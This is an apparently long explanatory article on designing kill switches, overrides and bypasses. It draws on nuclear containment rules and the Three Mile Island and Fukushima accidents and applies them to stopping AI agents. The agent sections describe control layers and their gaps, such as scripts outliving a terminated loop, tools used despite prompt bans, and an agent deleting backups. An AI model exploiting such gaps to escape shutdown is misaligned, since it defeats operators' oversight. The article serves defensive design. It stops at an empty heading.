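# Designing manual overrides and kill switches for safety-critical systems, from nuclear containment to AI agents

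## What shutdown controls are and the words used for them

A shutdown control stops a dangerous process, or seals it off from its surroundings, when the ordinary controls can no longer keep it safe. Examples include the emergency-stop button on a factory press, the circuits that drop control rods into a reactor core, the valves that cut off the fuel to a furnace, and the command that cancels every order from a malfunctioning trading program. In software, a shutdown control is usually called a kill switch, which stops a system or removes its ability to act with a single command. Some shutdown controls act automatically when a measurement crosses a limit, others need a person to activate them, and large installations generally have both.

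Anyone who designs or reviews such a control has to decide what triggers it, who may block it, how technicians can test it while the plant runs, and who may undo it. Engineers have worked out the answers in most detail for nuclear containment, the sealed building around a reactor, so most of the vocabulary below comes from that field.

### Control and protection

A control system keeps a process running within its normal range. In a reactor, it moves the control rods slightly in or out to hold the power steady. A protection system monitors the process for conditions it should never reach and, when it detects one, takes a protective action, such as shutting down the reactor or closing all the isolation valves. The protective action brings the plant to a safe state, the condition the designers want a shutdown to reach and hold.

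A reactor's control system may monitor many of the same parameters as its protection system, according to *Standard Format and Content*, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's (NRC) guidance for licence applicants. This overlap is a hazard because one faulty sensor could upset the process and also prevent the protection system from detecting the upset. Criterion 24 of the NRC's *General Design Criteria for Nuclear Power Plants*, the regulation that most of this vocabulary is based on, addresses the hazard by requiring the two systems to be separated. If a control component fails, or if a shared component fails or goes out of service, what remains must still meet every reliability, redundancy and independence requirement for protection.

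A protection system starts some actions as well as stopping the process, so "stops" is a slightly loose description. The NRC's *Incorporation by Reference of Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers Standard 603-2018* (2025) quotes an older definition of the protection system as the devices and circuits that generate the protective signals, from the sensors up to the input terminals of the actuators. Those signals trip the reactor, and in a serious accident they also trigger core spray, cooling water injection and containment isolation. The valves they operate fall outside that definition but belong to the wider "safety system", of which the NRC treats the protection system as a subset. A reviewer has to examine the whole safety system, because a valve can jam and fail to close even when the signal is correct.

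### The containment building and its valves

A containment is a thick-walled building of steel or lined concrete that encloses the reactor. Under Criterion 16, it must form an "essentially leak-tight barrier" against the uncontrolled release of radioactivity. But pipes pass through the wall to carry water, steam, air and instrument readings, and each one is a possible leak. Isolation valves on those pipes let fluid through in normal operation and shut the path in an accident. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report*, which covers a pressurised-water reactor design, describes a containment isolation system made up of selected parts of many other systems, to which the designers apply common rules. The isolation boundary is the full set of paths that must close to cut the hazard off from the outside.

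Criteria 54 to 57 govern those paths. What they require depends mainly on what lies at the inner end of the pipe.

| Criterion | Lines it covers | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| 54 | All piping systems that pass through the containment wall | Leak detection and isolation, with redundancy and reliability to match the importance of closing the line; periodic tests of the valves |
| 55 | Lines that form part of the reactor coolant pressure boundary, the pipework holding the reactor's own water | One valve inside the wall and one outside, each either automatic or locked closed |
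| 56 | Lines that open directly into the air inside the containment | One valve inside and one outside, each either automatic or locked closed |
| 57 | Lines that connect neither to the reactor coolant nor to the containment air | At least one valve, outside the wall: automatic, locked closed, or operable by hand from a distance |

The outer valve must be as close to the wall as practical, to limit the length of pipe between them that could break. A simple check valve, a flap that shuts when the flow reverses and cannot be operated by command, does not count as an automatic outer valve. Under Criteria 55 and 56, a designer may use a different arrangement for a class of lines, such as instrument lines, after showing that it is acceptable.

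The working rule is two barriers for each line, but Criterion 57 requires only one valve because the pipe can serve as the other barrier. A pipe that runs through the building as a closed loop, without opening into it, keeps the contaminated air out as long as it stays intact. Under the NRC's *Standard Review Plan 6.2.4 Containment Isolation System* (2007), which its staff use to judge applications, such a loop counts as a barrier only if it can withstand the heat and outside pressure of the accident, an earthquake, flying debris and the whipping of a broken pipe nearby.

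Not every line through the containment wall should close at once. A rule adopted after the Three Mile Island accident requires designers to classify the systems that cross the wall as essential or nonessential. The isolation signal must close the nonessential lines automatically. Essential lines, such as those carrying emergency cooling water, may have valves that an operator closes remotely, if the plant can detect leaks from those lines.

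### The single-failure criterion

The second valve is there to meet the single-failure criterion, which requires a safety system to still do its job after any one of its components has failed. The NRC definition separates active components, in practice those that have to move or change state, from passive ones such as a length of pipe. The designer assumes one failure at a time, but several failures with the same cause count as one, so a design does not meet the criterion if a single fire can burn through the cables to both valves on a line.

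A motor-driven valve that loses power stays where it was, which may be open. Under the NRC review plan, this is acceptable because the other barrier on the line still closes. The staff therefore check that no single fault in the power sources can prevent isolation of a line.

The criterion dates from 1971 and still has gaps. A footnote in the regulation describes the conditions for considering passive failures in fluid systems as "under development", and the introduction lists "systematic, nonrandom, concurrent failures of redundant elements" among matters not yet settled. Engineers now call these common-cause failures, in which one cause disables several supposedly separate channels at once, such as the same programming error in four identical computers. The usual defence is diversity, which means using different measured quantities or technologies so that one weakness does not disable every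 channel.

A protection system can fail to act when the plant needs it (a failure on demand) or act when nothing is wrong (a spurious trip). Designers trade one against the other through voting logic, the rule for how many channels must agree before the system acts. The *AP1000 Design Control Document* describes another pressurised-water reactor, in which high containment pressure in two of four divisions (written 2oo4) starts the emergency systems. A person can also start them with either of two manual controls.

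A protection system rarely has to act, so a fault in it can stay hidden for years. A proof test is a periodic test that reveals such faults. The NRC's Type C tests measure how much leaks past an isolation valve once it has closed.

### One valve through five operations

One example is the outer valve on a purge line, a large duct operators use to ventilate the containment. The line opens directly to the air inside the building, so Criterion 56 applies. In its review plan, the NRC anticipates closing times of five seconds or less for such lines.

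Initiation means starting a protective action. For example, if pressure in the building rises during a purge, the protection system detects it and sends a signal that closes the valve. In manual initiation, a person starts the same protective action, whatever the automatic system is doing. This differs from turning the switch of one valve, because one manual command should do everything that the automatic signal does. When the US Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), the NRC's predecessor, wrote its guide on manual initiation, some in the industry had argued that an operator could use the individual switches one after another. The AEC (1973) disagreed, because those switches would not start the supporting systems or put the steps in the right order.

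Now suppose the valve is shut and the signal is still present, but the operators want to vent the building. To open the valve, they must use an override, which blocks an active protective signal to allow an action the signal is meant to prevent. Operators did this at the Millstone 2 plant in Connecticut in 1978, according to the NRC's *IE Circular No. 78-19, Manual Override (Bypass) of Safety Actuation Signals* (1978). Turning the valve's switch to "closed" and then to "open" energised a relay that blocked the high-radiation signal and every other signal that should have closed the valve.

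A bypass takes a protective function out of service before there is any signal to defeat. An operating bypass is used when the function would interfere with the current mode of operation. During startup and cooldown of an AP1000, for example, the reactor's coolant pressure is expected to be low, so operators may block the low-pressure signal. The block lifts automatically once the pressure passes a set point. A maintenance bypass lets a technician repair or test equipment, such as one of the pressure sensors that command the purge valve. Criterion 21 permits a maintenance bypass only if enough working channels remain, or if the designer can otherwise show that the system is still reliable enough.

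The circuits normally hold the signal after the pressure has fallen, so somebody has to clear it, which is called a reset. In a sound design, a reset moves no equipment, and the purge valve stays shut until an operator separately commands it to open. The *U.S. EPR Final Safety Analysis Report* calls for a manual reset of automatic safety signals unless the designers can justify an automatic one. Restart comes afterwards, when an operator deliberately puts the stopped equipment back to work, in this case by opening the valve and resuming the purge.

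Wiring can easily blur these distinctions. At Salem 1 in New Jersey, buttons called "reset" worked as an override. Operators pressed them while a radiation monitor was still signaling for isolation, and could then open six valves. According to the NRC, the buttons also blocked the emergency cooling system's signal that would have closed the purge valves, and the operators did not know this.

### The same words in other industries

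The title of the 1978 circular treats "override" and "bypass" as synonyms, and usage still varies. In oil and chemical plants, a "maintenance override" is often what a nuclear engineer would call a maintenance bypass. The AP1000 designers use the word "block". A pilot overrides an autopilot by moving the controls against it.

Most people use "manual override" to mean any way a human can take over from a machine, including a stop button. In the narrow sense, an override prevents a protective action, whereas pressing a stop button starts one, which is called manual initiation. If a specification calls for "a manual override" without saying which is meant, its writer may get the opposite of what they wanted.

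Part of the disorder arises because many bodies write the rules, and their documents differ in force. The NRC is a federal regulator, and its regulations in Title 10 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR) bind applicants and licence holders. The General Design Criteria, in Appendix A to Part 50 of that title, set minimum requirements for water-cooled plants and serve as guidance for other types. An applicant may depart from them with a justification. NRC regulatory guides and the review plan are not binding, but an applicant who departs from the review plan must identify the differences and show that the alternative still satisfies the regulations. Applicants therefore have a strong reason to follow the published method.

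The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE) is a professional association, and its standards are voluntary until a regulator adopts them. The NRC has adopted two, IEEE 279 and IEEE 603. Plants with construction permits issued between January 1971 and May 1999 must meet either IEEE 279 or the 1991 edition of IEEE 603, and later applicants must meet IEEE 603-1991. In December 2025 the NRC proposed adopting the 2018 edition of IEEE 603, which has a clause on common-cause failure that the 1991 edition lacks.

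The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes international standards for electrical and electronic equipment, including IEC 61508 on the functional safety of electronic and programmable systems. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) publishes standards for most other fields, including standards for emergency stops on machinery. Both organizations' standards are voluntary unless a law, a regulator or a contract requires a company to follow them.

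The American rules may soon change. On July 1, 2026, the NRC proposed a 553-page revision of its reactor regulations, including Part 50. POWER's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the NRC's chairman expected the commission to consider a final version around the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

### How an AI agent runs

An AI agent is an AI model that a program runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act on other systems. The model consists of weights, often hundreds of billions of numbers set during training. Weights are stored on disk as files, which do nothing until they are loaded and which anyone with access can copy. To run the model, a company loads the weights onto inference servers, computers with specialised chips that take in text and calculate the model's reply. A large provider runs many copies of a model across several data centres, and each copy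 handles requests from many users.

The loop runs in a separate program, often on a different machine and sometimes at a different company. This program sends the model the task and a record of everything so far. The model's reply may contain a request to use a tool, for example to run a command, fetch a web page, send a message or start another agent. The program carries out the request, adds the result to the record and calls the model again. That record is most of what makes it the same agent from one step to the next, so another program with a copy of the record could continue the work elsewhere, using another copy of the weights.

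The agent's credentials (passwords, keys and digital tokens) determine what other systems will let it do, and its network access determines which systems it can reach. A scheduler assigns all these programs to machines and usually restarts any that stop, because a stopped program is normally a fault to repair. Operators start, stop and configure the whole system through the control plane, which is the cloud's management software.

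An operator could act on any of these parts: end the loop, tell the scheduler to remove the job, withdraw the credentials, cut the network connection or shut down the inference servers. Ending the loop does not stop any script the agent has already started on another machine. Shutting down the inference servers stops every agent that depends on them and cuts off all other users, but the script still runs. The designers of a nuclear containment can list the pipes through its wall before construction, whereas an agent with network access and a valid key can open new connections while it works.

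## Choose the state that the shutdown should leave behind

Closing the purge valve seals the containment, which is what the designers want in an accident. Many other systems have no state that is safe in every emergency. Nuclear fuel keeps producing decay heat after the control rods stop the chain reaction, so a reactor that is "off" still needs cooling. A crane that lifts scrap with an electromagnet drops its load if someone cuts the power. The designer of a shutdown control therefore has to name the safe state first, then check that the equipment reaches it both on command and when something breaks.

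### Which way a device fails

A valve that loses power or its signal can close, open or stay where it was. Engineers call these outcomes fail closed, fail open and fail as is. In one common type, compressed air holds the valve open against a spring, which shuts it when the air supply fails. If the designer reverses the spring, the valve fails open, which may suit a line that carries cooling water. Motor-driven valves usually have no spring, so they fail as is.

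The words "open" and "closed" can mislead because a closed valve stops the flow, whereas a closed electrical switch lets current through. In software, a security check that "fails closed" refuses every request when it breaks, and one that "fails open" allows them all. A specification is safer if it states the physical result.

The circuit that commands the valve also has a failure direction. In a de-energise-to-trip circuit, current flows while the plant runs, and the protective action follows when the current stops. Electromagnetic latches hold up the control rods of a pressurised-water reactor in this way, so a blown fuse drops the rods into the core. An energise-to-trip circuit needs power to act. Emergency cooling pumps have to work this way, and the valves for venting the containment at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan needed compressed air to open. Designers sometimes choose energise-to-trip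 circuits for fire-extinguishing systems too, because an accidental discharge would cause damage. These systems then need a dependable power supply and a monitor that detects broken wires, or a fault will stay hidden until there is a fire. The same fault would trip a de-energise-to-trip circuit at once, which reveals the fault but also makes spurious trips more common.

Criterion 23 of the NRC's General Design Criteria requires a protection system to fail into a safe state, or into another state the designers have shown to be acceptable, if it loses power or suffers fire, steam or flooding. The criterion does not specify which state is safe, and when two functions share a valve, one may need it to fail open and the other closed.

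### Three ways to stop a machine

IEC 60204-1, the international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories, which differ in when power to the motors and other actuators goes off.

A category 0 stop removes the power immediately. The standard's term for this is "uncontrolled stop", according to a manual from the motor manufacturer JVL. The controller no longer guides the motion, so the moving parts coast or rely on mechanical brakes. On ABB's IRC5 robot controller, this stop immediately cuts the power inside the drive units.

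A category 1 stop uses the motors to stop the machine and then removes the power. A heavy spindle stops sooner this way than if it coasts. The IRC5 manual, in *Protective stop and emergency stop*, describes a category 1 stop as the default for the robot's automatic stop. The motors brake the arm, and the controller cuts their power after about one second.

In a category 2 stop, the motors halt the machine and stay powered. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* gives the example of a robot arm that stays on its planned path as it stops. The arm can then hold a part in position and later continue from the same point.

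A machine with live motors can start moving again if its controller fails. Category 2 stops leave the motors live, so they are unsuitable for shutting down a machine when there is danger and suitable only for changing its operating mode, according to *Stop Category*, a glossary entry from the sensor manufacturer wenglor. *Robot stopping functions*, in ABB's safety manual, lists categories 0 and 1 for emergency and protective stops. The American standard NFPA 79 uses the same categories, according to Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations*.

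The choice between categories 0 and 1 depends on whether a short period of powered braking or an uncontrolled coast would do more harm. Category 1 also relies on the drive for braking, and the drive may be what has failed. A timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay limits that risk.

### The isolation condenser at Fukushima Daiichi unit 1

In March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami led to meltdowns in three reactors at Fukushima Daiichi. At unit 1, an automatic protective action closed valves as its designers intended, and this shut off the only cooling system that could have worked without electric pumps.

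That system was the isolation condenser, a tank of water with tubes running through it. Steam from the reactor condenses in the tubes, and the resulting water runs back to the reactor by gravity. The American Nuclear Society's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists it among the systems that can cool a boiling-water reactor without alternating current (AC). It could run for about eight hours before the tank needed more water, according to the Science Council of Japan's *Reflections and Lessons from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident (Second Report)* (2017), a working group record that does not represent the Council's official opinion. Unit 1 had two condenser loops, called trains A and B, each with four motor-driven valves. Three were normally open, and operators used the other, valve 3, to start and stop the train.

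The pipes carried reactor steam out through the containment wall, so a break in them could have released radioactivity. A detection circuit closed all four valves if it sensed a break. The circuit ran on direct current (DC), and the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident for Improving Safety* (2014) explains that losing this current triggered the circuit just as a broken pipe would. Closing the valves was safe for containing radioactivity but dangerous for cooling the fuel.

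The earthquake struck at 14:46 and the reactor shut down automatically. Both trains of the condenser started at 14:52, but they cooled the reactor faster than the permitted 55 °C per hour. The operators stopped both at 15:03, then used valve 3A to run train A in three short bursts, closing it for the last time at 15:34. The flood cut off AC and DC power at about 15:37.

| Valves in train A | Location | Power for the motor | Just before the flood | Afterwards |
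|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1A and 4A | Inside the containment | AC | Open | Closed or nearly closed |
| 2A | Outside | DC | Open | Closed |
| 3A | Outside | DC | Closed by an operator | Closed |

The motors needed power even to close the valves, which took 20 to 30 seconds, so the result depended on the order in which the supplies failed. The National Research Council infers that the detection circuit lost its current first, while the AC supply lasted long enough to drive the inner valves most of the way shut. Nobody could enter the containment to check. *The Damage and Accident Responses at the Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS*, from the official Japanese inquiry's Investigation Committee, likewise presumes that valves 3A and 3B were already closed and that the fail-safe function closed the others fully or almost fully. But an analysis by the Atomic Energy Society of Japan, which the Science Council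 of Japan summarises, found that train B's inner valves had stayed almost open. If so, powering the outer valves from a portable battery might have restarted that train.

The flood also put out the indicator lights in the control room, and the operators at first assumed that the condenser was working. The plant's owner, the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), told the working group that it had no manual or training for a loss of all AC and DC power. In its regular tests, staff moved the valves one at a time so that no steam would reach the condenser. The tests showed that each valve moved, but staff could not see the steam plume that a working condenser produces.

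Some DC power returned at around 18:00, and indicator lamps showed that valves 2A and 3A were closed. The operators opened both at 18:18 and confirmed that steam was forming, but closed 3A again at 18:25. TEPCO later explained that the steam had stopped and that the operators suspected the isolation signal had shut the inner valves. The operators had told the site's emergency centre that the condenser was working, but did not report turning it off. By about 18:30 they were convinced that the condenser had failed, but staff at the emergency centre did not fully understand this until 23:50. In the meantime, the staff took several hours to act on a request for batteries to open the reactor's relief valves. The National Research Council suggests that they may have missed the urgency because they believed the condenser was still cooling the reactor.

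The working group argues that valves that failed as is would have kept the condenser running for about eight hours and delayed the meltdown. Its own timeline weakens that argument, because valve 3A was already closed when the power failed and would have stayed closed. The benefit would have been at the inner valves, which nobody could reach and which needed AC power to reopen. If they had stayed open, the operators could have restored full cooling at 18:18 by opening 3A alone. Even that might have been too late, since TEPCO calculated that the water had fallen to the top of the fuel by 17:46. The Investigation Committee warned that such calculations depend heavily on their assumptions and may differ greatly from what happened.

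Unit 2 had a different cooling system, a steam-driven pump whose valves stayed in their current position if they lost power. High water in the reactor had stopped the pump automatically at 15:28, and an operator restarted it at 15:39, two minutes before the power failed. The valves stayed open and the pump ran for almost three days. If the flood had reached the power supply a few minutes earlier, the same design would have left the pump off. The operators could neither control nor monitor it, and the emergency centre at first thought unit 2 was in more trouble than unit 1. The Investigation Committee's *Wrap-up and Recommendations* points out that the pump could have stopped at any moment. The committee criticised the staff for relying on it instead of measuring the pressure and temperature in its water source and preparing a replacement.

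A reviewer can look for this kind of fault by listing every power supply and signal, working out where each valve goes if one of them fails, and repeating this for different orders of failure. The list should also include the instruments, because an operator who cannot see a valve's position may not know that it needs to move.

### An agent halfway through a task

Stopping a software agent prevents its next action but leaves the systems it was working on in whatever condition they had reached. Suppose an agent is migrating a database, changing how a company stores its records. If the whole migration runs as a single transaction, the database cancels it when the agent disconnects and keeps the old records. But large migrations often run in batches, each of which is permanent once it finishes. If an operator kills the agent after 40 of 100 equal batches, 40% of the records have the new layout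 and 60% have the old one, and a program that can read only one layout will fail on the rest. Waiting for the current batch to finish would still leave the records in two layouts. The designers have to create a safe intermediate state, for example by making every program able to read both layouts until the migration is complete.

An operator might kill an agent after it sends a payment instruction to a bank but before the reply arrives. The money may or may not have moved, and a replacement agent that tries again could pay twice. The usual defence is an idempotency key, a unique label attached to the instruction so that the bank's software can recognise a repeat and ignore it. The agent's program must store the key outside its own memory before it sends the instruction, because otherwise the key disappears when the program ends.

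Other services may also depend on the agent. If an agent that screens a shop's orders for fraud is shut down, the checkout must either accept every order unscreened or refuse them all. An agent that adjusts the cooling in a data centre might leave its last setting in place, which works until the load changes. The owner of each dependent service should choose what that service will do when the agent stops, and should do so before anyone needs the kill switch.

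Both kinds of trip circuit have equivalents for AI agents. A kill command is energise-to-trip, because it does nothing if the network fails to deliver it. A de-energise-to-trip version would give the agent credentials that expire after, say, five minutes unless the control plane renews them, so an agent that lost contact with its operators would also lose its access. But this version shares a weakness with the condenser's detection circuit, because a fault in the renewal service has the same effect as a decision to stop. Such a fault could cut off every agent at once, some of them halfway through a migration. The operators' display should therefore distinguish "stopped" from "no signal".

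Most planned shutdowns most closely match a category 1 stop. The program that runs the agent's loop stops accepting new work, finishes or reverses the current operation, saves the record and then exits. This requires designers to record, for each tool, whether an interruption is harmless and, if not, how to complete or undo the operation. The shutdown also needs a deadline. Kubernetes, a widely used scheduler, signals a program to exit and by default kills it if it is still running 30 seconds later. That may be too short for a long database operation, but enforcing the limit from outside the agent is sound because a malfunctioning agent then cannot prolong its own shutdown.

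### A ladder of stops for agents

Operators need milder options than termination, partly because they will hesitate to use a control that always causes damage. The AI Kill Switch Act includes graduated measures. A practical set of controls for an agent has four levels.

| Stop | What it preserves | What it risks | Evidence to save first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow down: limit the rate of actions or require approval for each | The task, the record and all connections | Harm continues, and one approved action may be enough to cause it | None, but increase the logging |
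| Remove tools: block writing, sending and paying | The record and the agent's ability to report on its work | Operations stay unfinished, and scripts already running elsewhere continue | A list of open operations and active sessions |
| Pause with state kept: stop calling the model and freeze the agent's programs | Memory, disk and record | Locks stay in place and block other users, requests time out, and someone may resume the agent too soon | None beforehand; copy memory and disk during the pause |
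| Terminate: end the programs, remove their machines and withdraw the credentials | Only what is already stored elsewhere | Operations stay half finished, dependent services fail, and evidence disappears | Memory, temporary disks, the record and any requests awaiting a reply |

Slowing an agent down suits behaviour that is odd but not clearly harmful, such as sending far more requests than the task needs, because it gives a person time to investigate. It offers little protection if the agent can delete a database with one command.

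Removing tools works only if the program that runs the agent's loop or the credentials enforce it. An instruction in the prompt not to use a tool leaves the tool available, and the model may use it anyway. Operators may want to keep some read access so the agent or its replacement can check whether a payment went through. But even read access can leak data, because a request for a web page can include confidential text in the address.

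A pause resembles a category 2 stop and is open to the same objection in an emergency. The agent stays loaded and its credentials stay valid, so a mistaken command could restart it. If the agent is causing harm, the operators should also cut its network connection and treat the pause as a step towards termination. They should freeze the whole machine from outside, so that any scripts on it stop too.

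Operators don't have to work through the shutdown levels in order. An operator who finds an agent deleting backups should go straight to whichever stop ends the deletion fastest.

The hardest timing decision is whether to preserve evidence before terminating the program. A running program's memory may contain encryption keys, downloaded scripts and half-sent requests that exist nowhere else. Termination erases them, and schedulers often delete the program's temporary disk at the same time. Copying everything can take minutes. If the agent is doing no further harm, or if pausing it and cutting its network access can contain it, operators should copy first and terminate afterwards. If neither measure stops the damage, for instance because the agent is destroying files on its own machine and the pause has failed, they should terminate it at once and accept the loss of evidence. Designers can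 reduce that loss by copying every tool request and result, as it happens, to a separate log that the agent cannot change.

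## Decide whether one signal or several should trigger the shutdown

During the accident at Three Mile Island unit 2 in Pennsylvania on March 28, 1979, the containment isolated when the pressure inside reached the level its designers had chosen. By then, reactor coolant had been escaping into the building for almost four hours. A shutdown with the right safe state and fast valves can still come too late if it depends on a measurement that the accident barely changes.

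### Late isolation at Three Mile Island

The accident began at about 4 a.m., when a relief valve on the reactor coolant system stuck open. Coolant filled a drain tank, overflowed and collected in a sump, a pit at the bottom of the containment. The sump pumps started automatically and sent the water to the auxiliary building next door, which had no containment. Operators switched the pumps off about half an hour later, after perhaps 8,000 gallons (30,000 litres) had left the containment.

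Only high pressure in the building could trigger its automatic isolation, and the setpoint was about 4 pounds per square inch (psi) above atmospheric pressure. The leak was small for such a large building, and coolers condensed much of the steam, so the pressure did not reach the setpoint until about 7:56 a.m.

Low pressure in the reactor coolant system had indicated trouble much sooner, automatically starting the emergency cooling pumps about two minutes into the accident. If that signal had also isolated the building, the valves on the sump line would have closed before the sump pumps started. The benefit would have been limited, though. The sump water was only slightly radioactive because the fuel was still intact, and much of the radioactive gas that later escaped took another route, through the pipes that draw off reactor coolant for cleaning and return it.

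The NRC's *TMI-2 Lessons Learned Task Force Status Report and Short-Term Recommendations* (July 1979) recommended that plants use diverse signals for containment isolation, as the agency's review plan already advised. The NRC (1979) then told operating plants to start carrying out the task force's recommendations, with some changes, as soon as possible and to commit to a schedule within 30 days. Another post-accident item, in the NRC's *Task II.K*, required every operating plant to review how its containment isolation started.

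The detailed requirements followed in 1980 as item II.E.4.2, titled "isolation dependability" in the NRC's *Task II.E.4*. The item covered diverse signals, a lower pressure setpoint, the sorting of lines into essential and nonessential, and what may happen on a reset.

Today the NRC's review plan calls for "diversity in the parameters sensed" to start isolation, with examples from the reactor coolant system, the secondary system that carries steam to the turbine, and the containment. The staff judge each plant's combination individually because designs differ. They also check that the pressure setpoint for nonessential lines is the lowest value compatible with normal operation. The 1980 guidance suggested that a margin of about 1 psi above the highest normal pressure should be enough to allow for instrument error.

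Purge lines and other open paths to the outside must also close on high radiation, but the NRC does not count radiation as one of the diverse parameters. A likely reason is that radiation rises only after radioactive material has escaped from the fuel or coolant system, so the signal may come late.

The plan's five-second closing time for a purge valve is measured from when power reaches the valve's actuator, so it excludes the time the measured quantity takes to reach its setpoint. At Three Mile Island, that took nearly four hours. A reviewer should therefore calculate the whole interval for each accident, from the first leak to the closed valve.

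### Different quantities and repeated channels

Using more than one signal can mean measuring several different quantities, such as building pressure and coolant pressure, or measuring one quantity through several channels. A channel is a sensor and the circuits that carry its reading to the voting logic.

Extra channels measuring the same quantity protect against broken instruments. They would not have helped at Three Mile Island, because each additional pressure sensor would correctly have read low. Measuring several quantities protects against an accident that leaves one of them almost unchanged. This matters most at the start of an accident, when operators may find it hard to tell which kind is under way, according to an NRC guide on accident instruments. The automatic triggers therefore have to cover several kinds of accident without anyone diagnosing the cause.

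*Method for Performing Diversity and Defense-in-Depth Analyses of Reactor Protection Systems* (Preckshot, 1994) distinguishes six kinds of diversity, including signal diversity and equipment diversity. Signal diversity means measuring different quantities. Two pressure sensors from different manufacturers provide equipment diversity, which helps if one model has a defect, but both would still have read low at Three Mile Island because both measure pressure.

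Preckshot wrote the method for the NRC because computers were replacing analog circuits. In analog systems, engineers could usually assume that any failure common to all channels would come from slow processes such as corrosion or early wear, whereas a shared programming error causes failure without warning. Under the policy that the NRC approved in 1993, an applicant must therefore assess what would happen if each such failure occurred during each accident in the plant's safety analysis. If the failure could disable a safety function, the plant needs a different way to perform that function or another function that protects the plant, with a documented reason to think that the same fault is unlikely to disable both. This backup can be a non-safety system if its quality is good enough. The NRC still updates its advice on the problem, most recently in *Guidance for Evaluation of Defense in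 Depth and Diversity* (2024).

### What the voting logic buys

If any one channel can trip the system, a single faulty sensor can cause a needless shutdown. Requiring two channels to agree reduces that risk, but a single dead sensor may then prevent a necessary shutdown.

A rough calculation needs these values:

- λ, the rate at which a channel develops a hidden fault that would stop it from responding: 0.02 a year, or once in 50 years.
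- T, the time between proof tests: one year.
- β, the share of failures that come from a common cause and affect every channel: 5%.
- s, the rate of spurious trips in each channel: 0.1 a year.
- r, the time it takes technicians to notice and correct a channel that has tripped by itself: one day, or 1/365 of a year.

The formulas below are approximations for small values of λT. For simplicity, they apply the same 5% share to hidden faults and spurious trips.

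| Logic | Probability of failure on demand | Result | Spurious trips per year | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1oo1 | λT/2 | 0.010, or 1 in 100 | s | 0.10, or one in 10 years |
| 1oo2 | [(1−β)λT]²/3 + βλT/2 | 0.00062, or 1 in 1,600 | (2−β)s | 0.195, or one in 5 years |
| 2oo2 | (1−β)λT + βλT/2 | 0.0195, or 1 in 51 | 2[(1−β)s]²r + βs | 0.0050, or one in 200 years |
| 2oo3 | [(1−β)λT]² + βλT/2 | 0.00086, or 1 in 1,160 | 6[(1−β)s]²r + βs | 0.0051, or one in 190 years |

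With one channel, a hidden fault can develop at any time between tests, so it lasts half the interval on average, which gives 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01. The NRC staff reasoned the same way about undetected holes in containments, assuming that a breach would last one and a half months at plants that might test every three months. One case behind the NRC's concern was the Palisades reactor, which ran for about a year and a half while isolation valves in a purge bypass line were locked open without anyone knowing.

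A 1oo2 system fails only if both channels have failed. The formula divides the squared term by three, rather than the four you would get by multiplying two averages of λT/2, because both channels are more likely to have failed late in the interval. A 2oo2 system fails if either channel has failed, so it is about twice as likely to fail as a single sensor. A 2oo3 system fails if any two channels have failed, and there are three such pairs, so the first term is three times that of the 1oo2 formula.

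Spurious trips are more common in a 1oo2 system than in a 2oo2 system. When either channel can trip the system, having two doubles the opportunities for a false alarm. A 2oo2 system trips falsely only if the second channel gives a false alarm before technicians have corrected the first, or if one cause affects both. With these numbers, a 2oo3 system is almost as dependable as 1oo2 and has almost as few spurious trips as 2oo2, but it requires buying and testing a third channel.

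Repairing a channel changes the voting logic. If a technician bypasses one channel of a 2oo3 system, the other two must agree to trigger a shutdown, and the probability of failure rises from 1 in 1,160 to 1 in 51 while the bypass lasts. Putting the channel in its tripped state instead leaves 1oo2 logic, which is dependable but prone to spurious trips. A fourth channel avoids both problems because bypassing one channel of a 2oo4 system leaves 2oo3 logic.

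Common-cause failures limit how much adding identical channels can help. Without them, the 1oo2 system would fail once in 7,500 demands instead of once in 1,600. Adding a third channel, and letting any one of the three trip the system, would improve the result only to about 1 in 2,000, and adding more identical channels could not improve it further. If all the dangerous failures came from an error in a shared program, β would be 100% and no logic in the table would be better than a single channel.

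These results cover the sensors and their circuits but not the valves. They assume that every proof test finds every fault and that the accident moves the measured quantity past its setpoint in time.

Suppose, for illustration, that one accident in ten fails to raise building pressure soon enough. The 2oo3 pressure system would then miss about 10.1% of accidents, and would still miss 10% with perfect sensors. Suppose the plant also monitors coolant pressure, which misses one accident in ten as well. If the misses are independent, letting either measurement trigger the shutdown reduces missed accidents to about 1%, while requiring both to agree raises them to about 19%, which is worse than using building pressure alone. If the two measurements tend to miss the same accidents, the improvement from letting either one trigger the shutdown is smaller.

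In the usual arrangement, the channels measuring each quantity vote among themselves, and any one quantity can trigger the protective action. In the AP1000, for example, agreement between two of the four containment pressure channels is enough, without confirmation from coolant pressure.

### The case for a single signal

Building pressure alone was a reasonable first choice of signal for containment isolation, because pressure pushes gas through leaks and a building at nearly normal pressure should release little. That reasoning failed at Three Mile Island because the sump pumps could move water out of the building without relying on its pressure.

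There are still good arguments for using one quantity. Each additional one needs its own sensors, setpoint and tests, and perhaps an operating bypass for startup. Needless isolations can also cut off cooling water to pumps or compressed air to instruments, which operators then have to restore while working out what happened. After repeated false trips, operators may learn to use the override before checking the reading.

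Voting partly resolves this objection. Three different quantities, each with 2oo3 logic and the failure rates above, would together cause about 0.015 spurious trips a year, or one in 65 years, compared with one in ten years for a single unvoted pressure sensor. However, this design needs nine channels instead of one, and more equipment means more maintenance errors, which the formulas do not include.

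Correct readings in harmless situations are harder to deal with. Coolant pressure can fall during an ordinary upset, and all the sensors will agree because the reading is true. Voting cannot prevent these trips, and it could not have produced an earlier trip at Three Mile Island. The designer has to move the setpoint, choose a quantity that better separates accidents from upsets, or make the trip less disruptive. The NRC's division of lines into essential and nonessential makes the trip less disruptive, because a needless isolation then closes mainly lines that the plant can spare for a while.

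One quantity is enough when it shows the hazard directly and early in every case that matters. On an industrial machine, for example, the danger is that somebody reaches inside, and a switch on the guard door detects the door opening before they can. A second switch is worth having in case the first sticks, but measuring something else would add little. Building pressure was a much less direct sign of the hazard it was meant to detect.

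### Warnings before OpenAI's response in July 2026

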